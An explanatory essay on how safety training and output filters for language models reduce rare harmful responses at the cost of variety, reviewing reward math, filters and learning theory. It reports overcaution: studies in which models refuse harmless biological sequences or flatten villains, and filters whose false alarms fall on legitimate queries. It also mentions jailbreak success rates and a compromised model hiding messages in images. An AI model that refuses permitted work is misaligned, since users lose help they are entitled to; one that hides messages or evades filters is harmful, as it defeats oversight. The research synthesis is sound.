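Many rewards come from people's choices between pairs of responses. Under the standard model of such choices, the reward gap between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, substitute this gap into the formula for the optimum. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, the trained model's odds of producing one rather than the other are the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to the power 1/β.

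With β at 0.1, the power is 10. If 60% of raters prefer one answer, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and 1.5^10 is about 58, so the trained model gives the majority's answer about 98% of the time. If 80% prefer it, the model gives it 99.9999% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1, and smaller values amplify the majority's preference even more.

An 80% majority is therefore enough to make the losing response a million times rarer than the winner. The reward depends only on how often each response won, so this training suppresses an opinion that one person in five holds as strongly as a dangerous response that raters rejected by the same margin.

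A larger penalty for harm would separate the two cases, but raters' pairwise choices can hardly provide one. At β = 1, making a harmful response a million times less likely relative to a harmless one would require raters to prefer the harmless response in all but about one in a million comparisons. No realistic set of ratings could establish a preference that strong, so the penalty would have to come from a rule or a separate judge.

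### Rewards of only 0 and 1

A developer can remove differences in reward between harmless responses by giving each of them a reward of 1 and each harmful response a reward of 0. Dymetman analyses such binary rewards for correct and incorrect answers, but the mathematics is the same for harm.

If the reward is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, training without a KL penalty does not favor variety. A model that always returns the same harmless sentence scores as well as one that keeps every harmless response in its original proportions. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimum multiplies the odds of a harmless response by exp(1/β) and leaves the proportions among harmless responses unchanged. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the original distribution conditioned on the response being harmless.

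Under these conditions, training can also make harmful outputs extremely rare while changing the output distribution very little. Reducing the probability of harm from 1% to 1 in 1,000 gives a KL divergence of 0.0067 from the original distribution. Reducing it to one in a million gives 0.01004, and reducing it to one in a billion gives 0.01005. However far the probability of harm is reduced, the divergence can't exceed −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005. In the example with unequal rewards, by contrast, each further reduction in harm took away more variety.

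However, a model learns nothing about quality from binary rewards for harmlessness. A developer who wants stories to be good as well as safe could give a reward of 1 to every response above a minimum standard, but giving better stories a higher reward than good ones would bring back the differences in reward between acceptable responses.

### Why real networks miss the target

A network writes one token at a time, so it can reproduce conditioning only by adjusting each token's probability for what may follow. Let S be the chance that the original model would finish a given piece of text harmlessly. The conditioned probability of the next token is

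p(token | text) × S(text + token) / S(text).

Suppose a model is equally likely to set a thriller in a library or in a bomb-maker's workshop. The library stories are harmless, but half of the workshop stories include usable instructions. Conditioning makes the workshop half as likely as the library and keeps usable instructions out of the workshop stories that remain. A network that can't predict S accurately may instead learn to avoid workshops altogether, which also loses the harmless workshop stories.

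Dymetman demonstrates a similar failure in a tiny model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last digits match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The model's choice of last digit depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the distribution conditioned on validity. The table shows what happens as training puts more weight on validity.

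| 1/β | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|
| 2 | 000 (37%), with the rest spread widely |
| 5 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 000 (97%) |
| 100 | 000 (99.6%) |

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a model with this restriction can be fully valid only if the middle digit determines the other two, which allows at most three sequences. But the restriction doesn't explain why training also dropped 111 and 222. A mixture of all three is just as valid as 000 alone and closer to the starting model, so it would score higher, but the training procedure failed to find it. Dymetman also reports collapse at high values of 1/β in a version flexible enough to represent conditioning exactly.

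GX-Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a real network, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. They asked it for a random number, 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. After ordinary training, the model gave only a single answer in all but one run. That answer was 1 in most runs, so it must sometimes have been 2, even though the starting model favoured 1. The theoretical optimum for equal rewards keeps the starting proportions, so it would still favour 1.

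Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. When training maximises reward alone, the size of each response's update depends on its current probability, so common responses gain on rare ones even when their rewards are equal. In an idealised model with one adjustable score per response, the logarithm of the ratio between responses i and j changes at the rate

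pᵢ × (Rᵢ − average R) − pⱼ × (Rⱼ − average R).

Suppose a model has two harmless responses in a ratio of 60 to 40, each with a reward of 1, and a harmful one with a probability of 1% and a reward of 0. By this equation, when training has made the harmful response a thousand times rarer, the harmless ones have shifted to about 93 to 7, even though the reward never favoured either of them. Progress also slows as harm becomes rarer, because the harmful response's own update shrinks with its probability. Each further tenfold reduction takes roughly ten times as long as the last.

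Sinha and colleagues describe collapse as inevitable, but their equation leaves out the KL penalty, which pulls the harmless responses back towards a 60 to 40 ratio. They propose dividing each reward by the response's probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. With rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, the final probabilities would be 56%, 44% and 0%. This method is sensitive to scoring errors, though. If the harmful response received a reward of 0.01 by mistake, the model would produce it 0.55% of the time.

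Sampling makes rare harm even harder to remove. A kind of harm with a probability of 1 in 10 million will probably not appear in a training run that draws a million responses, and the reward can't penalize a response the model never produces. The probability of that harm may still change, because a network produces all its responses with the same parameters, so an update meant to change one also changes others. This can help if learning to refuse one dangerous request teaches the model to refuse similar ones, but it can also remove harmless variety.

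Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found a pattern that fits such spillover. They asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of various sizes to write stories and measured the variety of characters, settings and genres. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger models trained to follow instructions generally wrote less varied ones. In their own training runs, models that fitted the training examples more closely produced less varied output, and adding more examples reduced variety further. The examples covered instruction following in general, so the study can't show how much suppressing harmful responses in particular affects harmless ones.

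### Aiming directly at the conditioned distribution

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) explicitly train toward the conditioned distribution and vary how they measure the distance to it. The choice of measure matters because KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions.

If the average is taken over the trained model's responses, the divergence is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to a forbidden response. Language models always give some, so training can't use this version directly. If the average is taken over the target's responses, the divergence is large when the model gives very little probability to a response that the target includes. This protects variety but barely penalizes rare harm. A model with a harm probability of 0.0001 that otherwise matched the target's proportions would have a divergence of only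 0.0001, so training would have almost no error left to reduce.

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of measures that lies between these extremes, and tested it on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each proof. Settings that favoured variety were the most likely of the methods compared to produce at least one successful proof in 256 attempts, while settings that favoured precision had the highest success rate on a single attempt. The variety setting is often the better choice for proofs because the checker discards failures. A developer can accept the same trade-off for harmful responses only if an equally reliable checker screens responses before they reach anyone.

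GX-Chen and colleagues argue that, contrary to the common view, the target affects how much variety survives more than the direction of the KL divergence does. A sufficiently flexible model, they say, can match a varied target with either direction. The direction does matter when the model is restricted, as Dymetman's is. The version that best covered the conditioned distribution kept much more variety than ordinary reward training did, but only about 39% of its sequences were valid.

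### Training on the worst responses

Another weakness of average reward is that good responses can make up for bad ones. Suppose one model gets a reward of 1 for 99 out of 100 responses and 0 for the other, which is harmful, while a second model gets 0.98 for every response. The first model averages 0.99 and the second 0.98, so the model that produces the harmful response scores higher.

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average reward over the worst fraction of responses. For the worst 1%, the two models score 0 and 0.98. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) trained two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, to maximise CVaR. Training began with all the responses and gradually narrowed to the worst ones, so that the models first learned what a good response looked like. The method did better than ordinary reward training, particularly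 on the most negative or toxic prompts.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model whose caution users can adjust. They compared it with models trained at fixed levels of caution, including the two 70-million-parameter models below. Higher scores mean safer responses or more positive film reviews.

| Training used the worst | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
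|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of responses | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 90% of responses | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

On safety, the more cautious training improved both the worst responses and the broader average. On film reviews, it improved the worst responses but lowered the broader average, although those scores varied a lot between runs.

The worst 10% of responses is a very broad category compared with rare harm. If one response in 10,000 is harmful, harmful responses make up only 0.1% of the worst tenth. Training will also push down the harmless 99.9%, including any responses that scored badly only because they were unusual. To concentrate on the harmful ones, a developer would have to train on roughly the worst 0.01%, which means drawing about 10,000 responses to a prompt to find one example. The harm-prone models that Angell and colleagues used for measurement could perhaps supply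 such examples with less sampling. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can needlessly reduce diversity in uses such as creative writing, but their main results don't measure this.

### Methods that preserve variety

Several training methods keep outputs more varied without lowering quality. None of the main results below measures rare harm, so the methods' effect on it has to be inferred from how they work.

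GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good enough responses become equally likely at the optimum. It picks the most probable good response as an anchor and raises the rewards of rarer good ones just enough to offset their lower starting probability. If the anchor starts at 90% and another good response at 10%, MARA sets the second response's reward higher than the anchor's by β × ln 9, or 0.22 when β is 0.1.

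In the random-number test, many MARA runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained the small chat model Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests and tested it on creative questions.

| Model | Quality | Distinct kinds of response | Difference in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| Ordinary reward training (RLOO) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual KL penalty | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
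| MARA, reversed KL penalty | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved quality and, with the reversed penalty, produced more distinct kinds of response. It did not restore the original differences in meaning.

In the example with rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0, a MARA threshold of 0.8 would make the two harmless responses equally likely and keep the harmful one a million times rarer. But if a harmful response mistakenly scored above the threshold, the optimum would make it as likely as the most common good response, even if it started at one in a million. Ordinary training with equal rewards would leave it about that rare. MARA therefore needs a separate, strict test for harm.

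*Soft preference learning*, from Slocum and colleagues, splits the KL penalty into a term with strength α that rewards variety and a term with strength β that keeps responses plausible under the reference model. At the optimum, the raters' odds are raised to the power 1/α instead of 1/β. When α is 1 and the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the answer that 60% of raters prefer makes up 60% of the responses.

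This is fair to minority opinions but dangerous when the minority response is harmful, since a harmful response that won 1% of its comparisons with a harmless alternative would appear 1% of the time. Raters' choices are also noisy. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the data they used, and that the method worked best with α between full proportionality and the standard setting. Even in that range, the method acts like a temperature applied to whole responses. If standard training gives a harmful response a probability of one in a million and a single harmless response the rest, doubling α raises the harmful response's probability to about one in a thousand. Unlike ordinary temperature, the method preserves the ranking of whole responses, so the text doesn't break down into nonsense as quickly.

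*Diverse Preference Optimization*, by Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), changes which pairs of responses the model learns from. For each prompt, it selects the most unusual of the good responses as the winner and the most ordinary of the bad ones as the loser. In one task, the original Llama 3.1 model named more than 10% of its invented characters Astrid. The new method produced up to 45.6% more varied character details than standard preference training. The choice of loser is a drawback for safety, because a rare harmful response would be the last of the bad ones to be selected, so training would seldom discourage it directly.

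Springer and colleagues preserve diversity by separating the choice of subject from the writing. During pretraining, each document begins with notes on its topic and other features. Post-training teaches the model how to respond given such notes, but not which notes to choose. Given a prompt, the model writes notes and then a response that follows them. The method reduced the loss of diversity about sixfold. Because the choice of notes keeps the breadth of the original web text, the model may still choose a dangerous subject, and safety then depends on how the model writes about that subject.

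*Mode-conditioned training* lets the user or the software choose which kind of response to request. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, trained models to associate each problem-solving strategy with its own label at the start of the prompt. Suppose one strategy never solves a problem, another solves it half the time, and the model uses the first in 99% of attempts. The chance that at least one of ten ordinary attempts succeeds is about 5%. Splitting the ten attempts evenly between the two strategies raises it to 97%. In a test on reasoning problems, a model trained this way needed 256 attempts to match what a standard model achieved in 1,024.

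*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) extends the idea to open-ended requests by training one model to play several numbered roles. The training rewards a response for differing from the other roles' responses, but only if it meets a minimum standard of quality. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 40 different answers, up from 18 before training. Its average score on general ability tests also rose. None of the eleven evaluation tasks tests for harmful responses.

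With labelled modes, a developer could use the varied roles for stories and leave them out for sensitive prompts. But each role has its own output distribution, so each needs its own safety test. If one role out of six had a harm probability of 1 in 1,000 and the others 1 in a million, users who cycled through all six would get a harmful response about once in 6,000 tries. Testing the model without a role might never reveal this risk.

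## What happens when the line between harmful and harmless is uncertain?

A developer who could perfectly distinguish harmful responses from harmless ones could remove the rare harmful ones and lose almost no variety. In practice, even where people agree on what counts as harm, the developer has to infer the boundary from examples or rely on a filter that sometimes misjudges responses. A cautious developer will then remove some harmless responses near the boundary.

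### Learning from valid examples alone

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) reduces inferring a boundary to a game. A *language* is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and an adversary secretly picks one as the target. At each step, the adversary shows the learner a string from the target. The adversary can choose any order, but every string in the target must eventually appear. The learner answers with a string it has not seen and is never told whether that string is in the target. It succeeds at *generation in the limit* if, from some step onward, every answer is an unseen string from the target.

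Whole numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose one candidate contains every positive whole number, and each of the others contains all the even ones plus the odd ones up to some cutoff. If the adversary has shown 1, 2, 3 and 8, the cutoff might be 3 or 5 or 1,001, or there might be no cutoff. Even numbers are valid in every case, so the learner can safely answer 10, then 12, then 14, but 7 would be a guess because the cutoff might be below it.

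A learner that outputs only even numbers is right from the first step, but it never finds out what the target is, because the odd numbers the adversary has shown always fit a candidate with a higher cutoff too. In 1967 Mark Gold proved that no learner can always identify the target, even for some simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can always generate from the target if the list of candidates is *countable*, meaning one could number them first, second, third and so on.

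Their method succeeds by narrowing its range. It keeps track of the candidates that fit the examples so far and generates from the smallest ones it can establish. Early on, it may generate from a candidate that is too large and make mistakes. Later, its outputs may cover only a vanishing share of the target.

### The clash between validity and breadth

In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a better method could avoid this narrowing. In their version, the learner trains on random samples from the target. They call the learner *consistent* if, as the samples accumulate, the chance that it can produce any invalid or already seen string falls to zero. It has *breadth* if the chance that it can produce every unseen valid string rises to one.

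They proved that for most collections of candidates, those whose target a learner can't identify, no learner can have both. The proof covers a large class of generators for which an algorithm can check whether a given string is a possible output, including generators that write one token at a time.

The number example belongs to this class of collections. A learner can't tell from any finite sample whether the target has a cutoff. A learner that can produce every odd number will be inconsistent if there is a cutoff, and one that stops at a cutoff will lack breadth if there isn't.

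Both definitions count any string the model can produce, however improbable it is. An ordinary language model can produce any string unless the software removes some of its choices, so by these definitions it has full breadth and no consistency, even if it produces an invalid string only once in a trillion attempts. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that can produce every valid string and almost never produces an invalid one, which is what a developer worried about rare harm would want.

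The result also depends on the learner seeing only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable collection if the learner also sees examples labelled invalid. In the number example, such a learner could assume that every number is valid until it sees one labelled invalid. If the adversary labels 7 invalid, the cutoff must be below 7. Post-training supplies such examples by marking responses as bad, so the researchers suggest it may reduce errors while limiting mode collapse.

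### Avoiding a harmful set as well

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a second unknown set, the harmful language. The adversary shows strings from both sets and labels each with the set it came from. Some strings belong to both, so a string first labeled valid may later be labeled harmful. The learner must eventually produce only new strings that are valid and not harmful. If only finitely many valid, harmless strings exist, or none, it must eventually output a stop symbol instead.

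They conclude that no learner can do this for every collection. The impossibility has little to do with breadth, because the learner needs only one new safe string at each step. A learner that drew all its answers from a tiny part of the safe set would still succeed, so the theorem applies to narrow learners as much as to varied ones.

The stop symbol makes the task harder. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always determine whether any safe string exists, even with full descriptions of both sets. They argue that their impossibility result still holds when the learner may output anything once the safe strings run out. If the result depended entirely on that difficulty, it would matter little in practice, since nobody expects a chatbot to prove that a question has no safe answer.

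They argue that a safe generator could compare any two candidates. If one is treated as valid and the other as harmful, and the generator finds no safe string, then the second contains the first. A learner could use these comparisons to choose the smallest candidate that fits the examples. They say this would eventually identify the target, which Gold proved is impossible. The argument has a gap, because always choosing the smallest candidate may never identify the target. Each wrong, smaller candidate is eventually ruled out, but if there are infinitely many, there may be no point by which all of them have been. In the number example, this learner could keep choosing some cutoff forever when there was none.

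The conclusion still holds, as a different example shows. Take three infinite piles of text: recipes, chemistry notes and threats.

| | Valid | Harmful | Valid and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | all recipes, all notes | all notes, all threats | all recipes |
| Alternative cases | finitely many recipes, all notes | finitely many notes, all threats | those recipes, and the remaining notes |

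The adversary starts as if an alternative case were true and shows every recipe that is valid in that case. The learner must eventually write a new chemistry note, because no new recipe would be valid. The adversary then labels that note harmful, shows one more recipe, and continues as if a slightly larger alternative were true. If this goes on forever, the adversary shows every recipe as valid and every note as harmful, so the main case was the true one. The learner has written infinitely many harmful notes, although there were always safe recipes it could have written.

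A learner that only had to avoid harm could write only recipes, which are always harmless. But its outputs would sometimes be invalid, like a chatbot's irrelevant answers. The task is difficult because the learner must produce outputs that are both valid and harmless without knowing the boundary of either category.

Anastasopoulos and colleagues also identify cases where safe generation is possible. If only finitely many valid strings are harmful, the adversary eventually shows them all, and a learner that never repeats what it has seen will avoid them. Safe generation is also possible if every pairing of a candidate valid set with a candidate harmful set leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner then assumes the smallest plausible valid set and the largest plausible harmful set, and generates from what remains. This reduces breadth, because the learner is unsure of both boundaries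 and so excludes some safe strings. The researchers conclude that, in practice, a very broad definition of harm can make the task intractable, while narrow definitions may be achievable.

### Partial breadth

Kalavasis and colleagues say a learner lacks breadth if it misses even one valid string. Other researchers measure how much of the target it covers. To compute the *density* of a learner's outputs, they list the target's strings in a fixed order and track, as n grows, the share of the first n that the learner ever produces.

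By this measure, validity need not reduce breadth. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) recounts the pair's earlier proof that a learner can reach a density of one half for every countable collection and still eventually make no mistakes. One half is the best possible because the adversary can use up one string for each one the learner produces, even if the learner knows the target. If the learner gives nine answers per example, the ceiling is 90%.

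An average can hide large gaps, though. Suppose a learner produces every whole number except 2–3, 4–6, 8–11, 16–20 and so on, where each gap starts at the next power of two and is one number longer than the last. The learner misses only about 0.02% of the first million numbers, and its output has density 1, but the gaps grow without limit. If nearby numbers represent texts on similar subjects, the learner is omitting whole subjects.

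Kleinberg and Wei therefore also measure coverage within every large region. They prove that for some countable collections, any learner that eventually stops making mistakes must leave arbitrarily large regions almost empty. Their later paper, *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), shows that the best guaranteed local coverage can be anything from zero to one half, depending on the collection. When strings vary along a single dimension, one learner can achieve the best coverage for every target. With two or more dimensions, a learner that does best on one target may have to do worse on another, so its designer has to decide which targets matter most.

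### Occasional errors

The original game also requires the learner to eventually stop making mistakes. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, allow mistakes to continue at a limited rate. A learner that errs at steps 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes infinitely many mistakes, but only seven in the first million steps, and its error rate approaches zero. The paper proves that for some uncountable collections, a learner cannot succeed with finitely many mistakes but can with an error rate that approaches zero. For any given error rate above zero, other collections require that rate, and for the worst ones the adversary can prevent the learner from ever producing a correct string. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) uses a similar framework that scores learners by precision and recall, roughly the share of their outputs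 that are valid and the share of the target that they cover.

A vanishing error rate is closer than perfect avoidance to what developers want, but these results don't include a separate harmful set. Adding one can make low error rates impossible even for a countable collection. In the recipe example, the adversary can wait until nearly all of the learner's outputs are chemistry notes before it shows another recipe. Those notes are right in the alternative case but wrong in the main one. If invalid and harmful outputs both count as errors, no learner can keep its error rate below one half in every case.

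### From worst cases to trained models

These theorems assume the worst choice of target, and most also assume an adversary who presents the examples in the worst order. Real training data isn't arranged to mislead the model, and it has statistical regularities that Kleinberg and Mullainathan say developers should use. The impossibility proofs also need infinite sets, but real outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them. The guarantees are just as far from practice, because they hold only "eventually", which may be later than any training run could last.

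The theorems also don't describe a typical case, because an impossibility theorem of this kind can be proved with just one troublesome collection of candidates. Anastasopoulos and colleagues point out that the harmful set could be as simple as all strings containing the word "bomb", which a program could easily avoid. The theorems do establish that more computing power or a different architecture can't always make up for missing information about the boundary. Finding out how much variety a particular model loses near that boundary requires measurement.

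### What a filter's mistakes cost

When harmful outputs are rare, even a filter with a low error rate can block many more harmless outputs than harmful ones. If 100 of a million outputs are harmful, a filter that catches 99% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones will stop 99 harmful outputs and about 10,000 harmless ones. About 99% of what it blocks is harmless, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to 1.

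The effect on variety depends on which harmless outputs the filter blocks in those 10,000 mistakes. In the table, 2% of harmless outputs are unusual, and the filter always blocks 1% of all harmless outputs.

| How the filter treats unusual outputs | Ordinary outputs blocked | Unusual outputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Same as ordinary ones | 1% | 1% |
| Ten times as likely to block them | 0.85% | 8.5% |
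| Blocks only unusual ones | 0% | 50% |

Mistakes spread evenly across harmless outputs barely change variety, because they leave the relative proportions of those outputs unchanged. If the mistakes all fall on unusual outputs, half of those outputs disappear. The overall false-alarm rate is the same in each row, so a developer can't tell from it which has happened.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, an early prototype refused too many harmless queries. A later version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which Anthropic describes as not statistically significant.

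*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses two classifiers. The first needs little compute and checks the model's internal state during every conversation. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block the response. In a month-long trial that scored real traffic without blocking it, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. At these rates, out of a million queries, about 55,000 would get a second check and 500 would be refused. Some of those 500 may have been real attempts to get dangerous help, so the false-alarm rate could be below 0.05%.

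The improvement from 0.38% to 0.05% may be partly due to a different baseline. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, their version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic. The newer system was also harder to break. People trying to get around it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, a little over a quarter of the older design's rate.

Even if all 500 refusals per million queries were mistakes and fell on an unusual 2% of queries, the filter would block only 2.5% of that group. But the mistakes could all fall on the 0.1% of queries closest to the forbidden subjects, such as legitimate questions about toxins, and the filter would then block half of those queries.

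Some evidence suggests that mistakes cluster this way. Cunningham and colleagues found that the detector alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, though they give no figures. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested one specialised area, biological sequences, and found high refusal rates. The models themselves refused, without a separate filter.

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
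|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused more than a third of the harmless sequences. Many of these refusals were avoidable, since Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins but made less than a fifth as many mistaken refusals. Neither model's mistaken refusals would have much effect on an average over all traffic, because few people ask a chatbot about biological sequences.

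### Releasing only what several models agree on

A filter can't help if nothing in the output reveals the harm. For example, a model could hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture so that no inspection can detect it. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require deciding whether an output is harmful. It uses k models, at least s of which are safe, though nobody needs to know which ones.

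1. Pick one of the models at random and draw a response from it.
2. Have every model compute the probability that it would have produced that response.
3. Release the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If the response is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe and each gives some harmful response a probability of one in a million, while the third gives it 20%. The two lowest probabilities average one in a million, and all three average about 6.7%. The software divides the first average by the second to get the chance of releasing the response, which is about one in 67,000 each time it comes up. If all three models had given the response the same probability, the software would release it whenever it came up.

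Whatever counts as harmful, the combined system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. If each of those models has a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the combined risk is at most 10 in a million. This protects against a flaw in a minority of the models. It does much less against a jailbreak that works on all of them, because then they all produce the harmful response.

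The drawback is that the system may abstain. If a single round releases a response with probability Z, the system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, the chance that all R rounds release nothing. When there are two models and only one needs to be safe, Z is the *overlap* of their output distributions, which is the sum, over all responses, of the lower of the two models' probabilities.

Two harmless models can overlap very little when they write long, varied text. For example, they might write the same text except at points where either of two words would do, with one model picking the first word 60% of the time and the other 40%.

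| Points with a choice | Overlap | Abstention with R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 53% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 4.4% | 64% |

Each small difference in taste makes it less likely that both models would have written the same text with similar probability. If both models always chose the first word, they would never abstain, so wider distributions lead to more abstention here. But abstention depends on how much the distributions overlap, which width alone doesn't determine. Two models with identical distributions overlap completely, however varied their outputs are, while two models that each always write a single sentence don't overlap at all if their sentences differ.

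Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap between current language models may be exponentially small for long text. They tested consensus sampling on images, using two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in each picture. Across 30 prompts, consensus sampling never released a picture with a hidden number. The method abstained 37% of the time with R set to 1, 10% at 3 and never at 4, though the last result was probably luck, since the formula gives about 6%. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so the test left out the differences between safe models that cause most of the difficulty.

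Even when it doesn't abstain, the method removes unusual outputs. It can't distinguish a brilliant answer that only one model would give from an answer that only a compromised model would give, so it rejects both most of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can do better on worst-case risk and abstention together. Some loss of unusual outputs is unavoidable in this setting, where nobody can inspect an output for harm and the only evidence is the probability each model assigns to it.

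*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. After the last rejection, it flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or release one of the rejected responses, even though that response failed the agreement test. Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap between the models instead, for example by having large models give hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final text. Models that share a target distribution in this way would abstain less, and their outputs could still be varied if that distribution were wide. However, most of what only one of the large models would have written would be lost.

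## Do creative, dissenting and exploratory outputs overlap with harmful ones?

When a judge can recognise harm by reading a response, how much useful diversity is lost by removing harmful responses depends on how closely they resemble the unusual responses people want. A story about a torturer, an unpopular opinion and an unexpected solution to a programming task are all unusual, but some resemble harmful responses much more than others do.

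### Disturbing stories and dangerous details

A story can horrify its readers without helping anyone commit a crime. OpenAI (2025) makes this distinction in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. A model may describe gore where an artistic context makes it appropriate, but it must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, with quantities, temperatures and times, in any context. The Model Spec's ban on sexual content involving minors also covers fiction.

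If a developer removed every response that contained a working drug recipe, nearly all stories about drug dealers would remain, and most novelists would lose little. Readers of a thriller about a drug dealer need to believe that the dealer can make the drug, but they don't need the real reaction temperature.

Propaganda is a harder case. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, gives fictional propaganda as an example of creative content that could do harm. A demagogue's speech in a novel has to be persuasive to work as fiction, but anyone can copy it out of the novel. Making the speech less persuasive reduces the risk but also makes the fiction worse. Anthropic leaves such cases to Claude's judgment, asking it to weigh the value of the creative work against the possibility that someone is using fiction "as a shield". The constitution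 also lists refusing to engage with fiction as a fault to avoid.

### Villains who shout

Models seem to lose far more dark material than a ban on harmful instructions would require. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 models and variants play 800 characters from fiction. Each model received a character profile and a scene to continue in character, and another model deducted points for lapses. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

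Yi and colleagues blame safety training for the drop in scores, but some of their results don't fit this explanation well. Most of the drop comes between flawed characters and egoists, and a character who is only selfish is hardly dangerous. When playing villains, the models lost more points on loyalty (3.74 on average) than on cruelty (3.33), although only 23 of the villains were loyal. The paper describes the Claude models as strongly safety-trained and emphasizes their poor scores, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 had the two lowest villain scores. The study also doesn't compare versions of the same model with and without safety training.

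In the original scene of the paper's main example, a manipulative queen tries to seduce a paranoid king to get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match with physical threats. If safety training caused the change, it removed the scheming and added violence. The models portrayed Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*, well (an average deduction of 1.29) and Kate, the cold manipulator in *East of Eden*, badly (3.70). Training a model to be honest might make deceit harder to portray, or a convincing schemer may take more skill to write than a brute.

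The study didn't measure harm. It therefore can't show whether GLM-4.6, which played villains best, also gives more harmful responses.

### Less conflict on the page

*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model from before and after post-training. Each version completed published stories that had been cut off at four different points, and a classifier labelled the main emotion in each sentence. The table shows the results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

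| Share of sentences | Human authors | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, so some reduction brought it closer to them, but post-training cut conflict to well below the human level. Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after the first stage. Continuations of the same opening also became more alike, and the variation in their style fell to about 40% of the base model's.

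A quarrel over dinner presumably counts as conflict here, so most of what disappeared was probably harmless. Li and colleagues do not attribute the loss to safety training, and they point out that raters who prefer conventional stories, or demonstrations written in businesslike prose, could also cause it.

Models also tend to add morals to their stories. In *StoryScope* (2026), AI stories scored roughly 20% higher than human ones on a scale of explicitness and moralising, and used dialogue for philosophical debate more often (59% against 34%). *Lighting Up or Dimming Down* (2026) found moralising in 25% of a model's contributions to joint writing and tone policing in 20.8%. All its reported percentages are multiples of 1/24, so the sample may have been as small as 24. A writer quoted in *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) complained that every story ended with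 a trite moral.

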